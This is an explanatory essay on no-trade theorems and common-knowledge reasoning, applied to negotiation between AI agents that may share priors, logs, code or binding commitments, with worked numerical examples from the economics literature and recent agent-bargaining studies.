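# No-trade theorems and bargaining among mutually transparent AI agents

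## What can AI agents see of each other, and what do they trade?

AI agents are programs that act for a person or a firm, searching, making offers and closing deals without asking their owner at every step. Most now run on large language models. They already trade with one another. In Project Deal, a week-long experiment in December 2025, agents bargained on behalf of about seventy people at the AI company Anthropic and closed 186 deals over real goods (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, *Who Should Know What?*, 2026). Economists have long studied how trade depends on what the parties know about each other. The answer may be different for AI agents, because an agent can in principle show its counterpart things that a human trader cannot, such as its complete records or its own code.

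A buyer's agent and a seller's agent are haggling over a used laptop. The seller would accept as little as $400, because a shop has offered her that much. The buyer would pay up to $600, the price of a comparable machine elsewhere. These limits are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices each would accept rather than walk away. The $200 between them is the *surplus*, or gains from trade, which a deal creates and the two sides divide. At a price of $450, the buyer gains $150 and the seller gains $50.

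When two agents negotiate the sale of a laptop, *transparency* can mean several things, which affect the negotiation very differently. If neither agent sees anything of the other, they haggle much as people do and may give up before they find a price that suits both. If the buyer's agent can read the laptop's diagnostic log and finds two overheating shutdowns last month, it will lower its estimate of what the laptop is worth. If it learns instead that the seller would take $400, its estimate doesn't change, but it knows that a deal is possible and that an offer of $405 might be enough. If it can read the code of the seller's agent, it could work out how that agent will answer each offer. And if it can verify that the seller's agent has committed to $550 and cannot go lower, haggling is pointless and the buyer's agent can only accept or refuse.

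### Information about the world

The overheating log is evidence of what the laptop is worth to any owner, and only the seller's side has it. People have trouble passing on such information even when they want to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how multi-agent AI systems can go wrong, uses the old example of a used car. The owner of a sound car would gladly reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot take her word for it and may turn down a good car. An agent could hand over the log itself, and might not even need to show all of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms whose agents deal with other firms' agents, lists methods, often cryptographic, by which an agent can certify a claim such as "sufficient funds" without disclosing the account balance. A seller's agent could in principle use such a method to certify that a laptop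 passed its stress test.

Agents may also start with the same beliefs. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before learning anything, say a one-in-ten chance that a laptop of this model and age has a failing circuit board. If both agents start from the same probabilities, they have a *common prior*, and any later disagreement between them comes from what each has learned since. Human traders have no particular reason to share a prior, but software agents might, since different people can have copies of the same agent act for them, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023).

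There is some evidence that copies think alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between the errors of any two copies was about 0.70. They calculate the equivalent number of independent forecasters as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ the correlation, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were worth barely more. The errors of agents from different model families were also correlated, at 0.40. These results don't prove that the agents had a common prior, because the questions came from a test about popular misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlation, and the models were far smaller than frontier models.

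A shared prior also does not give one agent the other's private information, since the copy working for the buyer has not read the seller's log. Hadfield and Koh (2025) add in *An Economy of AI Agents* that researchers know little about whether AI systems hold stable beliefs, or what they believe about the beliefs of others.

Beliefs about beliefs matter because much of the theory requires *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If both agents read the laptop's listing in a shared log that also records who has read what, the listing is common knowledge for practical purposes. If each agent finds a recall notice by itself, the notice is not common knowledge, because neither can tell that the other has seen it. Software agents can easily keep shared logs, so common knowledge could be easy to establish, but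 a log doesn't give an agent a motive to write in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats information as a strategic asset that a selfish party has reason to guard, and concludes that more capable AI may not solve the problem by default.

### Reservation prices

A buyer's agent needs to know its owner's limit to know when to walk away, but the seller's agent could use the same number to raise the price. Erdogan and colleagues describe a user who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tests language models haggling under four arrangements: both agents know both limits, only the buyer's agent knows both, only the seller's agent knows both, or each agent knows only its own. Agents can negotiate without revealing their limits. In one of the paper's negotiations, a seller's agent with a limit of $1.29 presented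 $1.95 as a "fair price".

Software can reveal a buyer's or seller's price limit without anyone deciding to disclose it. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. In a transcript from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the seller's private notes include a cost of $23.24 and the buyer's include a budget of $56. The experimenters remove these notes before the other side sees the message. A marketplace that let everyone see the full logs would expose both limits.

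An agent that hides its notes may still reveal private information through the way it bargains. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an insurance customer whose agent uses a cryptographic proof to hide her budget from the insurer. The agent makes large concessions early and then levels off sharply, and a sophisticated insurer can infer from this pattern that her budget is close to $3,000.

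Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, measured how much a buyer's agent indirectly reveals about what its customer would pay. The agent shopped for headphones in 720 conversations, and another model read each transcript and estimated the customer's maximum price. Some agents had a dollar budget and an order to keep it secret. For these, each extra $100 of true budget raised the estimate by only $21. Other agents had no dollar figure, only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights. For these, the estimate rose by $100 for each extra $100, and by $93 even after the experimenters removed every personal detail from the transcript, because the signal lay in what the agent asked about and which price gaps it deliberated over. The "true" budget in these cases was the level the experimenters had written the description to suggest, so the result shows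 how well a model can infer the budget of a type of shopper, which is a slightly weaker finding than inferring one person's limit. The results also suggest that giving an agent only a number and an order to keep it secret is safer than describing the customer.

### Code and strategy

Suppose the seller's agent runs a short script that opens at $700, comes down $50 a round, and stops at $400. Anyone who reads the script can predict every offer and learn the reservation price. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, states that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot.

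Agents that run on language models are harder to read. Hadfield and Koh note that such a model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers whose workings remain largely mysterious. Operators also usually hide the standing instructions that steer it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) expected that computer systems could become much better than people at making their inner workings legible, but wrote that the systems of the time could not yet do it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) still treat partial access as the usual case, where an agent can ask its counterpart test questions or knows only that the two belong to the same model family.

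Even without understanding a line of the seller's agent's code, a buyer's agent could learn a good deal about its strategy by putting a hundred trial offers to a copy of it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton proposes a more careful version, in which agents let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only what a bargain requires. Clifton doubts that this would always work, since the behaviour of a very complex system may be impossible to summarise and take a lot of computation to simulate.

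### Commitments

An agent's code shows what it will do now, but its owner can later replace the code. A commitment rules that out. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, counts the ability to commit credibly among the key factors in bargaining, from trade to international conflict. In the laptop example, if the buyer's agent can prove that it is unable to pay more than $450, the seller does best to accept, because the shop would pay only $400. But if the seller's agent has already committed to accept no less than $550, there is no sale and the two sides lose the $200.

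An agent's unbacked promise may be less credible than a person's. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) explains that an owner can start and end agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose, and its promises are cheap talk. Software agents can instead use a smart contract, which is a program, typically on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically once its conditions hold. The buyer's agent could lock $450 into a contract that pays on delivery, and the seller's agent could check it.

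Owners have good reasons to restrict this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises firms to require explicit approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment, and to set cancellation periods for large ones. Both are sensible protections against a faulty or manipulated agent, but they also make the agent's agreement provisional, which the other side knows.

### What the agents trade

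How much this matters depends on why the two sides are trading. Suppose the agents are haggling over the laptop and also consider a $50 bet on whether its manufacturer will cut prices this month. The bet is *speculation*, because both sides would accept it only if their estimates differed, and one side wins what the other loses. If the seller's agent is eager to bet, the buyer's agent should consider that it may have read something relevant.

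An *exchange of goods valued differently* doesn't require disagreement about facts. Suppose the buyer owns a monitor worth $30 to him and $80 to the seller, and she has a spare charger worth $10 to her and $40 to him. If they swap, she gains $70 and he gains $10, for a total gain of $80. To find this swap, the buyer's agent needs to know only that she would prefer the monitor. If it also knows her exact values, it can demand the charger plus $60 in cash, which reverses the split without increasing the total. Erdogan and colleagues call the first use of information *value discovery* and the second *value capture*. An agent that pushes too hard for capture can lose the deal.

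*Insurance* depends on not knowing whether a loss will occur. If a board has a one-in-ten chance of failing and needing a $300 repair, the expected bill is $30. A buyer who could not easily find $300 in a bad month would pay $45 for a promise to cover the repair, and a seller with savings would make that promise for $35. Both can gain from the trade even if they agree on the odds. But if both agents read a diagnosis that settles whether the board will fail, no risk remains to insure and the $10 surplus disappears.

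The remaining case is *bargaining over the division of a surplus*, as in the haggling over the laptop's price. The two sides have $200 to divide if the sale goes through and nothing if it doesn't. Knowing the other side's limit can prevent a needless failure to agree, but it can also encourage a demand that makes the sale fail.

### Where the price lands

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Selling the laptop at $450 is a Pareto improvement on no sale. Raising the price from $450 to $500 is not, because the buyer pays $50 more. An outcome is *efficient* when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Every price from $400 to $600 is efficient, so the agents cannot choose among these prices by efficiency alone.

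Equilibrium cannot single out a price either. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Suppose each agent names one number at the same moment, and the sale goes through at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, the rule that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use in each round. If both name $500, the buyer's agent would lose the deal by bidding less and pay more by bidding more. The seller's agent would lose the deal by asking more and receive less by asking less. Both naming $500 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both naming $450 or both naming $590. It is also an equilibrium for the buyer's agent to bid $0 and the seller's agent to ask $1,000, because neither can then bring about a sale alone except at a price worse for it than walking away. Agents can be stuck there even if they know each other's limits perfectly.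 When the strategies are programs that read each other before acting, a Nash equilibrium is called a *program equilibrium*, and it can sustain cooperation that ordinary play cannot.

The *Nash bargaining solution* picks out one price, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. For the laptop at price p, the product is (600 − p)(p − 400). At $450 it is 150 × 50 = 7,500, and at $500 it reaches its maximum of 100 × 100 = 10,000. When money is all that counts for both sides, the solution is the midpoint between the reservation prices. Nash derived it in 1950 from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as equal gains for parties in identical positions. In 1982 Rubinstein reached essentially the same result by modelling the haggling itself, with two rational players who alternate offers and lose something by every delay, as *Do LLM Agents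 Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts. Software may depart from this model in how much it loses by delay. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that an AI agent runs short of computing power before it runs short of time, so it can keep many negotiations open and hold out longer in each.

### Less trade, or better trade

One might expect agents that see more of each other to trade less. This expectation rests on the no-trade theorem, which holds roughly that rational agents with a common prior will not bet against each other once it is common knowledge that both are willing, because each agent's willingness is evidence that the bet is bad for the other. Copies of one model with access to shared logs might come closer to the theorem's conditions than human traders have. They might also extend this suspicion to ordinary sales. If a seller's agent readily accepts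 $450 for a laptop, the buyer's agent might take that as evidence that the laptop is worth less.

The opposite expectation is that AI agents will trade better. DiGiovanni and Clifton trace many lost deals to private information that the parties have no incentive to disclose and to promises that they cannot make binding. Agents that can disclose information and make binding commitments on agreed conditions could recover those deals. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to cut the costs of finding a partner, negotiating and enforcing a contract, which would make many deals that are now too small worthwhile. They also expect that consumers' agents may hold information back to get a better price, which would reduce the transparency on which the hope of better trade depends.

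## Why do rational agents with shared beliefs refuse to bet against each other?

The no-trade theorem grew out of Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the two have learned different things. Since a bet requires two different estimates, the result suggests that two such people cannot keep a bet going once their estimates are common knowledge.

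### Information as a partition

Aumann describes the world as a list of possible *states*, exactly one of which is true. Each group of states that an agent cannot tell apart, given its information, is a *cell*, and the cells together form the agent's *partition*.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives a small example, recast here in terms of an asset's price. There are four equally likely states, and the asset pays $1 in states 1 and 4. The buyer's agent can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}. The seller's agent can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or is 4. Suppose the true state is 2. The buyer's agent knows the state is 1 or 2, so it puts the chance of a payout at 1/2 and values the asset at 50 cents. The seller's agent knows the state is 1, 2 or 3, so it puts the chance at 1/3 and values the asset at 33 cents.

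Each agent can work out the other's estimate. The seller's agent would estimate 1/3 in states 1 and 2, and the buyer's agent would estimate 1/2 in every state. These estimates differ without contradicting Aumann's theorem because they are not common knowledge. The seller's agent cannot rule out state 3, where the buyer's agent would know only that the state was 3 or 4. The buyer's agent would then have to allow that the seller's agent had seen state 4 and was certain of a payout. The seller's agent therefore doesn't know that the buyer's agent knows its estimate.

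To find out what is common knowledge, we have to follow such chains to the end. Liang pictures an ant that starts on the true state and can walk from any state to any other in the same cell of either agent's partition. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state the ant can reach. Here the ant can walk from state 2 to states 1 and 3, and from 3 to 4, so it can reach all four. The seller's agent's estimate is not common knowledge, because it would have to be 1/3 in all four states, and in state 4 it is 1.

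### Aumann's proof

Let C be the set of states that the ant can reach, and let A be the event that the agents are estimating. An ant that enters a cell can walk all over it, so C consists of whole cells of agent 1's partition. If it is common knowledge that agent 1's probability for A is q₁, then that probability is q₁ in every one of those cells:

P(A and cell) = q₁ × P(cell)

Summing over the cells gives P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C). But C also consists of whole cells of agent 2's partition, so the same sum gives P(A and C) = q₂ × P(C). Hence q₁ = q₂. This step relies on the common prior, which makes P the same in both sums.

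The same arithmetic applies to a school. If every class is half girls, then the school is half girls. When the same pupils are regrouped into sports teams, those teams cannot all be one-third girls.

### How announcements lead to agreement

Aumann's theorem covers agents whose estimates are already common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied how agents could reach common knowledge by repeatedly announcing their probabilities and revising them based on what they hear.

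Liang works through an example with nine equally likely states. Suppose an asset pays $1 in states 3 and 4. Bob's partition is {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} and Carly's is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, {9}. If the true state is 1, Bob knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he values the asset at 33 cents. Carly knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so she values it at 50 cents. If Carly buys the asset from Bob for 40 cents, she expects to gain 10 cents and he expects to gain about 7, even though the trade creates no value.

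Now let both announce their probabilities, honestly and at the same moment, round after round.

| Round | Bob | Carly | States an onlooker could not rule out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Bob and Carly learn nothing from the announcements in round 1. Bob would have said 1/3 if he had seen either {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and Carly already knew that he had seen one of these. Bob already knew that Carly had seen {1,2,3,4}, because it contains every state he considers possible. So they repeat their announcements in round 2, and Carly learns from Bob's repetition that he saw {1,2,3}. If he had seen {4,5,6}, he would have inferred from Carly's 1/2 that the state was 4 and announced a probability of 1. Carly therefore lowers her probability to 1/3, and the two agree.

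Carly adopted Bob's number instead of compromising because his refusal to change it was evidence about what he had seen, while he learned nothing new from her number.

The trade at 40 cents would collapse even without the announcements. Bob knows that Carly would pay 40 cents only if she had seen {1,2,3,4}. If he had seen {4,5,6}, he would infer from her offer that the asset was certain to pay $1, and he would keep it. So if he is willing to sell, he must have seen {1,2,3}. Carly can infer this from his acceptance, and she should then withdraw her offer because the asset is worth only 33 cents to her too.

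With a finite number of states, the process always ends in agreement, and it takes fewer steps than the total number of cells in the two agents' partitions, which is six here. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs a conversation in which two rational agents say 1/4 four times in a row, appearing to have settled, and then both move to 3/4. The paper proves that any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation, unless one agent claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. An auditor reading the chat logs of two trading agents therefore couldn't conclude from persistent disagreement alone that either was irrational.

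### Exchanging estimates and exchanging evidence

The same estimate can rest on different amounts of evidence. Aumann imagines two people predicting the next toss of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything. If one has seen a single head, her probability of heads is 2/3, and if the other has seen a single tail, his is 1/3. Once they compare numbers, both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses would also give 2/3, and one head in four would also give 1/3. If her 2/3 comes from one toss and his 1/3 from four, they have seen two heads in five tosses, and the right answer is 3/7, or about 43%. Aumann's result implies that they would still agree after enough rounds of revision if they share a prior about how many tosses each was allowed, but they could get the right answer immediately by showing each other their tosses.

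Agents can also agree on an estimate that their combined evidence would overturn. In another of Liang's examples, there are four equally likely states and the event holds in states 1 and 4. One agent can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and the other can tell {1,3} from {2,4}. Both estimate the probability of the event at 1/2 in every state, so they agree from the start and their announcements reveal nothing. If the true state is 1, their combined information would show that the event is certain and that an asset paying $1 if it holds is worth $1, but both agents would price the asset at 50 cents. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare because almost any small change to the probabilities removes them. Different evidence then leads to slightly different estimates, so each estimate reveals the evidence behind it.

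Whether agents share their estimates or their records matters for the design of AI marketplaces. Agents that share only estimates will normally reach the same conclusions as agents that share records, but they may take longer and have to reason very precisely about what each estimate implies.

### From disagreement to trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about trade. They begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Their theorem assumes rational agents and four further conditions:

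- The starting allocation is efficient, judged by what the agents believed before anyone received private information. Agents who have just finished trading on complete, competitive markets are in this position.
- The agents have a common prior.
- The agents are risk-averse, which means that they prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, or are at least indifferent between the two.
- When they agree on a trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible (whatever one side receives, the other gives up) and that every agent finds it acceptable.

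Under these conditions, no agent strictly gains from the trade. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all.

The proof turns the trade into a contract that the agents could have signed earlier. Suppose the agents have received their private information, and it is common knowledge that they all expect a certain trade to leave them at least as well off, and that at least one expects to be strictly better off. Let C again be the set of states that the ant can reach. Before anyone learned anything, the agents could have signed a contract to make this trade if the state turned out to be in C, and to do nothing otherwise. C consists of whole cells of each agent's partition, and in each of those cells the agent expects the trade to leave it at least as well off. Averaging over the cells, every agent would have expected to do at least as well with the contract as without it,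 and at least one would have expected to do better. The starting allocation was therefore not efficient, which contradicts the first condition.

The proof still has a gap, because the contract depends on the agents' private signals as well as on the harvest, while the starting allocation only has to be efficient among trades that depend only on the harvest. Milgrom and Stokey therefore replace the contract's payments for each possible harvest with their average across signals. Agents who don't love risk are no worse off with the average. Because the agents agree on how the signals relate to the harvest, they all calculate the same averages, so the payments still balance.

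The theorem needs slightly less than a common prior. Traders can disagree about the odds of a good harvest, as long as they agree on how likely each crop report would be given a good harvest and given a bad one. They will already have bet on that disagreement to reach the efficient starting point, and a report they all interpret the same way gives them no reason to bet again.

Milgrom and Stokey mention that Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's line about never joining a club that would have him as a member.

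### Why one step of suspicion is not enough

A trader might think it sufficient to ask whether the other side would still accept. Milgrom and Stokey show that it isn't. In their example, which we can give to Bob and Carly, Bob wins $1 from Carly if a price rises and pays her $1 if it falls. There are five possible signals, with these probabilities:

| Signal | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
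| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Bob can tell only whether the signal is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5}, and Carly can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2,3} or {4,5}. The true signal is 3. Bob knows that it is 3 or 4, so he puts the chance of a rise at 0.20/0.30, or two in three. Carly knows that it is 2 or 3, so she puts the chance of a fall at two in three. If they reason no further, Bob bets on a rise and Carly bets on a fall.

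Suppose Bob considers what he could learn from Carly's acceptance. If the signal is 3, she thinks a fall is more likely and accepts. If it is 4, she knows only that it is 4 or 5, puts the chance of a fall at 5/9, and also accepts. So he learns nothing from her acceptance and still bets. Carly reasons the same way about him. They bet even though each now knows that the other is willing.

Bob and Carly rule out the bet only if they reason all the way from the extreme signals to the middle. At signal 1, Carly knows that a rise is four times as likely as a fall, so she refuses. When Bob knows only that the signal is 1 or 2, the bet can therefore go ahead only at signal 2, where he would probably lose, so he refuses too. The same reasoning applies from the other end: Bob refuses at signal 5, so Carly refuses when she knows only that the signal is 4 or 5. If Bob knows only that the signal is 3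 or 4, he can then work out that Carly will accept only at signal 3, where a rise and a fall are equally likely. His expected gain is zero, so he declines if he is even slightly risk-averse.

An AI agent that models its counterpart only one level deep would make a bet that a more thorough agent would refuse. The no-trade theorem applies to agents that carry their reasoning about each other through to the end.

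### Markets where traders see only a price

On an exchange, a trader usually sees a price and never meets the counterparty. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, showed that the no-trade argument still holds there, provided traders understand how the price depends on what others know. He compares this to a seminar speaker who states a proposition and offers to bet on it. Listeners who know nothing about it won't take the bet, because the speaker has studied the subject. The only takers will be people with a counterexample in mind, so the speaker shouldn't offer the bet.

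Tirole considers a *purely speculative* market, in which the traders' gains add up to zero and no one is using the asset to offset a risk they already carry. A trader who is free to stay out, and who doesn't love risk, will take part only if the expected gain is at least zero given what the trader knows and what the price reveals. Because the traders share a prior, their expected gains, averaged over the signals consistent with the price, must also add up to zero. None of these averages is negative, so all of them are zero. Risk-averse traders therefore stay out, and risk-neutral traders may trade but don't expect to profit.

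This leaves one common reason to speculate, which is buying a share to resell it later for more than its dividends justify. If the last date is known, traders can rule out such a profit by working backwards, as Xandri Antuna (2011) explains in *Notes on "On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations"*. The share is worthless after its last dividend, so just before that dividend a trader will pay no more than it is expected to bring. The same reasoning fixes the price one date earlier, and so on back to the present. With no last date, a bubble can persist if traders look only one period ahead, but Tirole showed that it disappears once each trader plans over the whole future. A trader must eventually sell out to profit from a bubble, and a finite group of traders can't all sell out because someone has to hold the shares.

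A market without speculative trade can still have informative prices. Milgrom and Stokey prove that when markets reopen after traders receive private information, there is always an equilibrium in which no one trades and the change in prices reveals all of that information. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a manufacturer cuts its prices, another pays $1 if it doesn't, and each sells for 50 cents. News that is four times as likely if a cut is coming as if it isn't would move the tickets to 80 cents and 20 cents without any changing hands. Low trading volume among AI agents would therefore not by itself show that prices in their market failed to reflect information.

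### What the theorem leaves alone

Most everyday trade, such as the sale of the laptop, starts from an inefficient allocation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem doesn't rule out insurance either. Tirole points out that one step of his proof fails when a trader has a risk to offset, because that trader may knowingly accept an expected loss, like the laptop buyer who would pay $45 to cover an expected repair bill of $30.

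Agents with shared beliefs can also trade for liquidity. Suppose a firm has to pay its staff on Friday and owns a claim that will pay $100 in a month. It may sell the claim for $97 to someone with idle cash. Both agree that the claim will pay $100, and both gain, because the firm needs money sooner than the buyer does.

In practice, motives are often mixed, and the buyer of the claim may wonder whether the firm selling it needs cash or has heard that the debtor is in trouble. The buyer's agent would have less reason for suspicion if it could see the firm's payroll date and bank balance. Transparency about the seller's information can therefore make a useful trade easier while discouraging a purely speculative one.

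### What transparency can and cannot supply

People rarely have common knowledge of each other's probability estimates. Aumann notes that two people would have it if they told each other their estimates and trusted each other, but a trader who hopes to profit has a reason to misstate hers. A shared log that both sides can check would give AI agents common knowledge of the evidence without relying on anyone's honesty.

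The theorem also requires common knowledge of how the agents think. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem omits. These include common knowledge of which prior the agents share and common knowledge that each agent updates it by the standard rule of probability. People can only guess at one another's priors and update rules. Two agents that run on short, readable programs could check them by reading each other's code, though reading a language model's code would reveal much less.

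But no amount of access creates a common prior. An agent that reads another's prior may find that it differs from its own, and this gives it no automatic reason to change. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On that view, every disagreement comes from a difference in information, and enough transparency would remove it. Aumann grants that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do go on disagreeing, but adds that they may suspect each other of systematic errors.

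*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) gives an example of trade between agents with different priors. A security pays $1 in states 1 and 4 and loses $1 in states 2 and 3. One agent can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and the other can tell {1,3} from {2,4}. The first agent's prior probabilities for states 1 to 4 are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and the second agent's are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Whatever the true state, the first agent expects the security to lose 33 cents and the second expects it to gain 33 cents. Both estimates are common knowledge, so announcing them changes nothing, and the second agent buys from the first.

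In this example the agents could still stop the bet by sharing their evidence, because together they know the exact state. Galanis also shows that agents can refuse to bet even without a common prior, if one party is sure to know the answer. Suppose a blockchain contract pays out according to a data feed, and everyone knows that the feed's operator always learns the result before others. If the operator is allowed to trade, no one should bet against the operator, whatever their priors.

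Neither remedy works when the question is still open after everyone has shared what they know. In the $50 bet on whether the laptop's manufacturer will cut its prices this month, the two agents might read all of each other's records and still disagree, with one putting the chance at 60% and the other at 40%. Each would then expect to gain $10 from an even bet, so they will bet even though each can see exactly why the other disagrees.

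## When would AI agents speculate anyway?

The no-trade theorem assumes that agents share a prior, reason about each other without error, and have common knowledge of the trade they are considering. Any of these assumptions may be false for AI agents. They may also not be risk-averse. An agent told only to maximise expected profit is indifferent to risk, so it might trade even when it expects no gain.

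### Different priors

*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) recounts Samet's 1998 proof that either the agents' beliefs could have come from a common prior, or there is a bet that they would all accept. The bet is a set of payments that add up to zero in every state, and each agent expects to gain from it no matter what the agent has observed. Galanis lists Morris (1994) and several others who linked common priors to the absence of trade in similar ways.

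For two agents, the proof is geometric. Each agent has a set of priors that could explain its beliefs after each possible observation. If the two sets have no prior in common, a flat boundary separates them. The equation of that boundary has one coefficient for each state, and these coefficients are the payments in the bet.

Such a bet can be hard to spot. Suppose two agents both think there is a 50% chance that the laptop's manufacturer will cut its prices and a 50% chance that memory chips will get cheaper. The first agent thinks a price cut is 70% likely if chips get cheaper and 30% likely if they don't. The second thinks chip prices make no difference. They have no reason to bet on the price cut alone. But they could agree that, if chips get cheaper, the first agent will pay the second $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if the manufacturer cuts its prices. That ticket would be worth $7 to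 the first agent and $5 to the second, so each would expect to gain $1. People seldom bother to write contracts like this, but software agents could search for them with little effort, so a small difference in priors might lead to more speculation among agents than among people.

Whether copies of one model share a prior depends on how their inputs differ. If only one copy has read a diagnostic log, the copies differ in information, which the theorem allows for. But a prompt that tells one copy to be sceptical changes the estimate it draws from the same evidence, much as a different prior would. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a small model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Raising the randomness of the model's word choice from a low setting to a standard one reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54.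 Training on human preferences raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models.

A copy with access to its counterpart's prompt could check what estimate it would have given under that prompt. If that matched the counterpart's estimate, this would show that the disagreement came from the wording and not from evidence, and the copy would have little reason to bet money on its own estimate. But the owner may have chosen the wording deliberately, and may want the agent to act on it.

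### Bets that no priors can support

Galanis proves that a bet on a security fails whatever the agents' priors are if and only if the security is *threshold verifiable*. This means that, among the states the agents cannot jointly rule out (the ones Liang's ant can reach), some agent could make one observation proving that the payoff is below a certain level and another proving that it is above that level.

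Suppose a claim pays $10, $20, $30 or $40. The seller's agent can tell whether the payoff is in {10, 20} or {30, 40}, so whatever its prior, its estimate is at most $20 in the first case and at least $30 in the second. The buyer's agent can tell only whether the payoff is in {10, 30} or {20, 40}, so it doesn't know which of the seller's agent's two cases holds. The seller's agent's estimate is therefore not common knowledge, and the agents can't make a trade in which both estimates are common knowledge.

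Now suppose that the seller's agent can tell only whether the payoff is an extreme value, {10, 40}, or a middle one, {20, 30}. No observation by either agent now puts the payoff on a known side of any threshold that another observation would put it on the other side of. Priors that support a trade therefore exist:

| Payoff | Seller's agent's prior | Buyer's agent's prior |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30% | 5% |
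| $20 | 40% | 30% |
| $30 | 10% | 45% |
| $40 | 20% | 20% |

The seller's agent values the claim at $22, whether it learns that the payoff is either $10 or $40 or that it is either $20 or $30. The buyer's agent values the claim at $28, whether it learns that the payoff is either $10 or $30 or that it is either $20 or $40. Both estimates are common knowledge, and the agents can trade the claim at $25.

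The general proof works the same way. If the security isn't threshold verifiable, the ranges of payoffs an agent might face after its different observations all overlap. One can then give each agent a prior under which its estimate is the same whatever it observes, and choose a different estimate for each agent. This half of the proof assumes that the payoff differs from state to state.

So knowing who has access to what information can stop a bet even between agents that would never agree on the odds. If everyone knows that one trader's agent reads a drug company's trial results and would recognise a clear success or a clear failure, the others should not accept its offers. By contrast, Galanis suggests that catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster such as a hurricane strikes, depend on everyone knowing that no scientist can predict the disaster with certainty.

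Agents can lose this protection during a conversation. Galanis adds a fifth state to the four-state example in which agents with different priors traded. In this state the security pays $5, and the first agent would know it. At first there can be no common-knowledge trade. But once the first agent announces an estimate other than $5, the second rules out the fifth state, which returns them to the original example, and they trade. The theorem also covers only trades in which both estimates are common knowledge, and this is rare on an anonymous exchange.

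### How much talk agreement takes

Even agents with a common prior need time to reach agreement. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson asked how long they must talk when each may know a great deal.

Suppose Bob and Carly take turns announcing their estimates of an asset that pays between $0 and $1. Let B be the estimate Bob has just announced and C the one Carly announces next. Carly has heard B, so her estimate takes into account everything that B conveys. It follows that, averaged over the prior,

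average of C² = average of B² + average of (C − B)²

If their estimates still differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the last term is at least δε², so each message raises the average square of the latest estimate by at least that much. That average can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. To agree within 10 cents with 90% probability, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages, and to agree within one cent, at most 100,000. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows, and software could exchange that many messages quickly.

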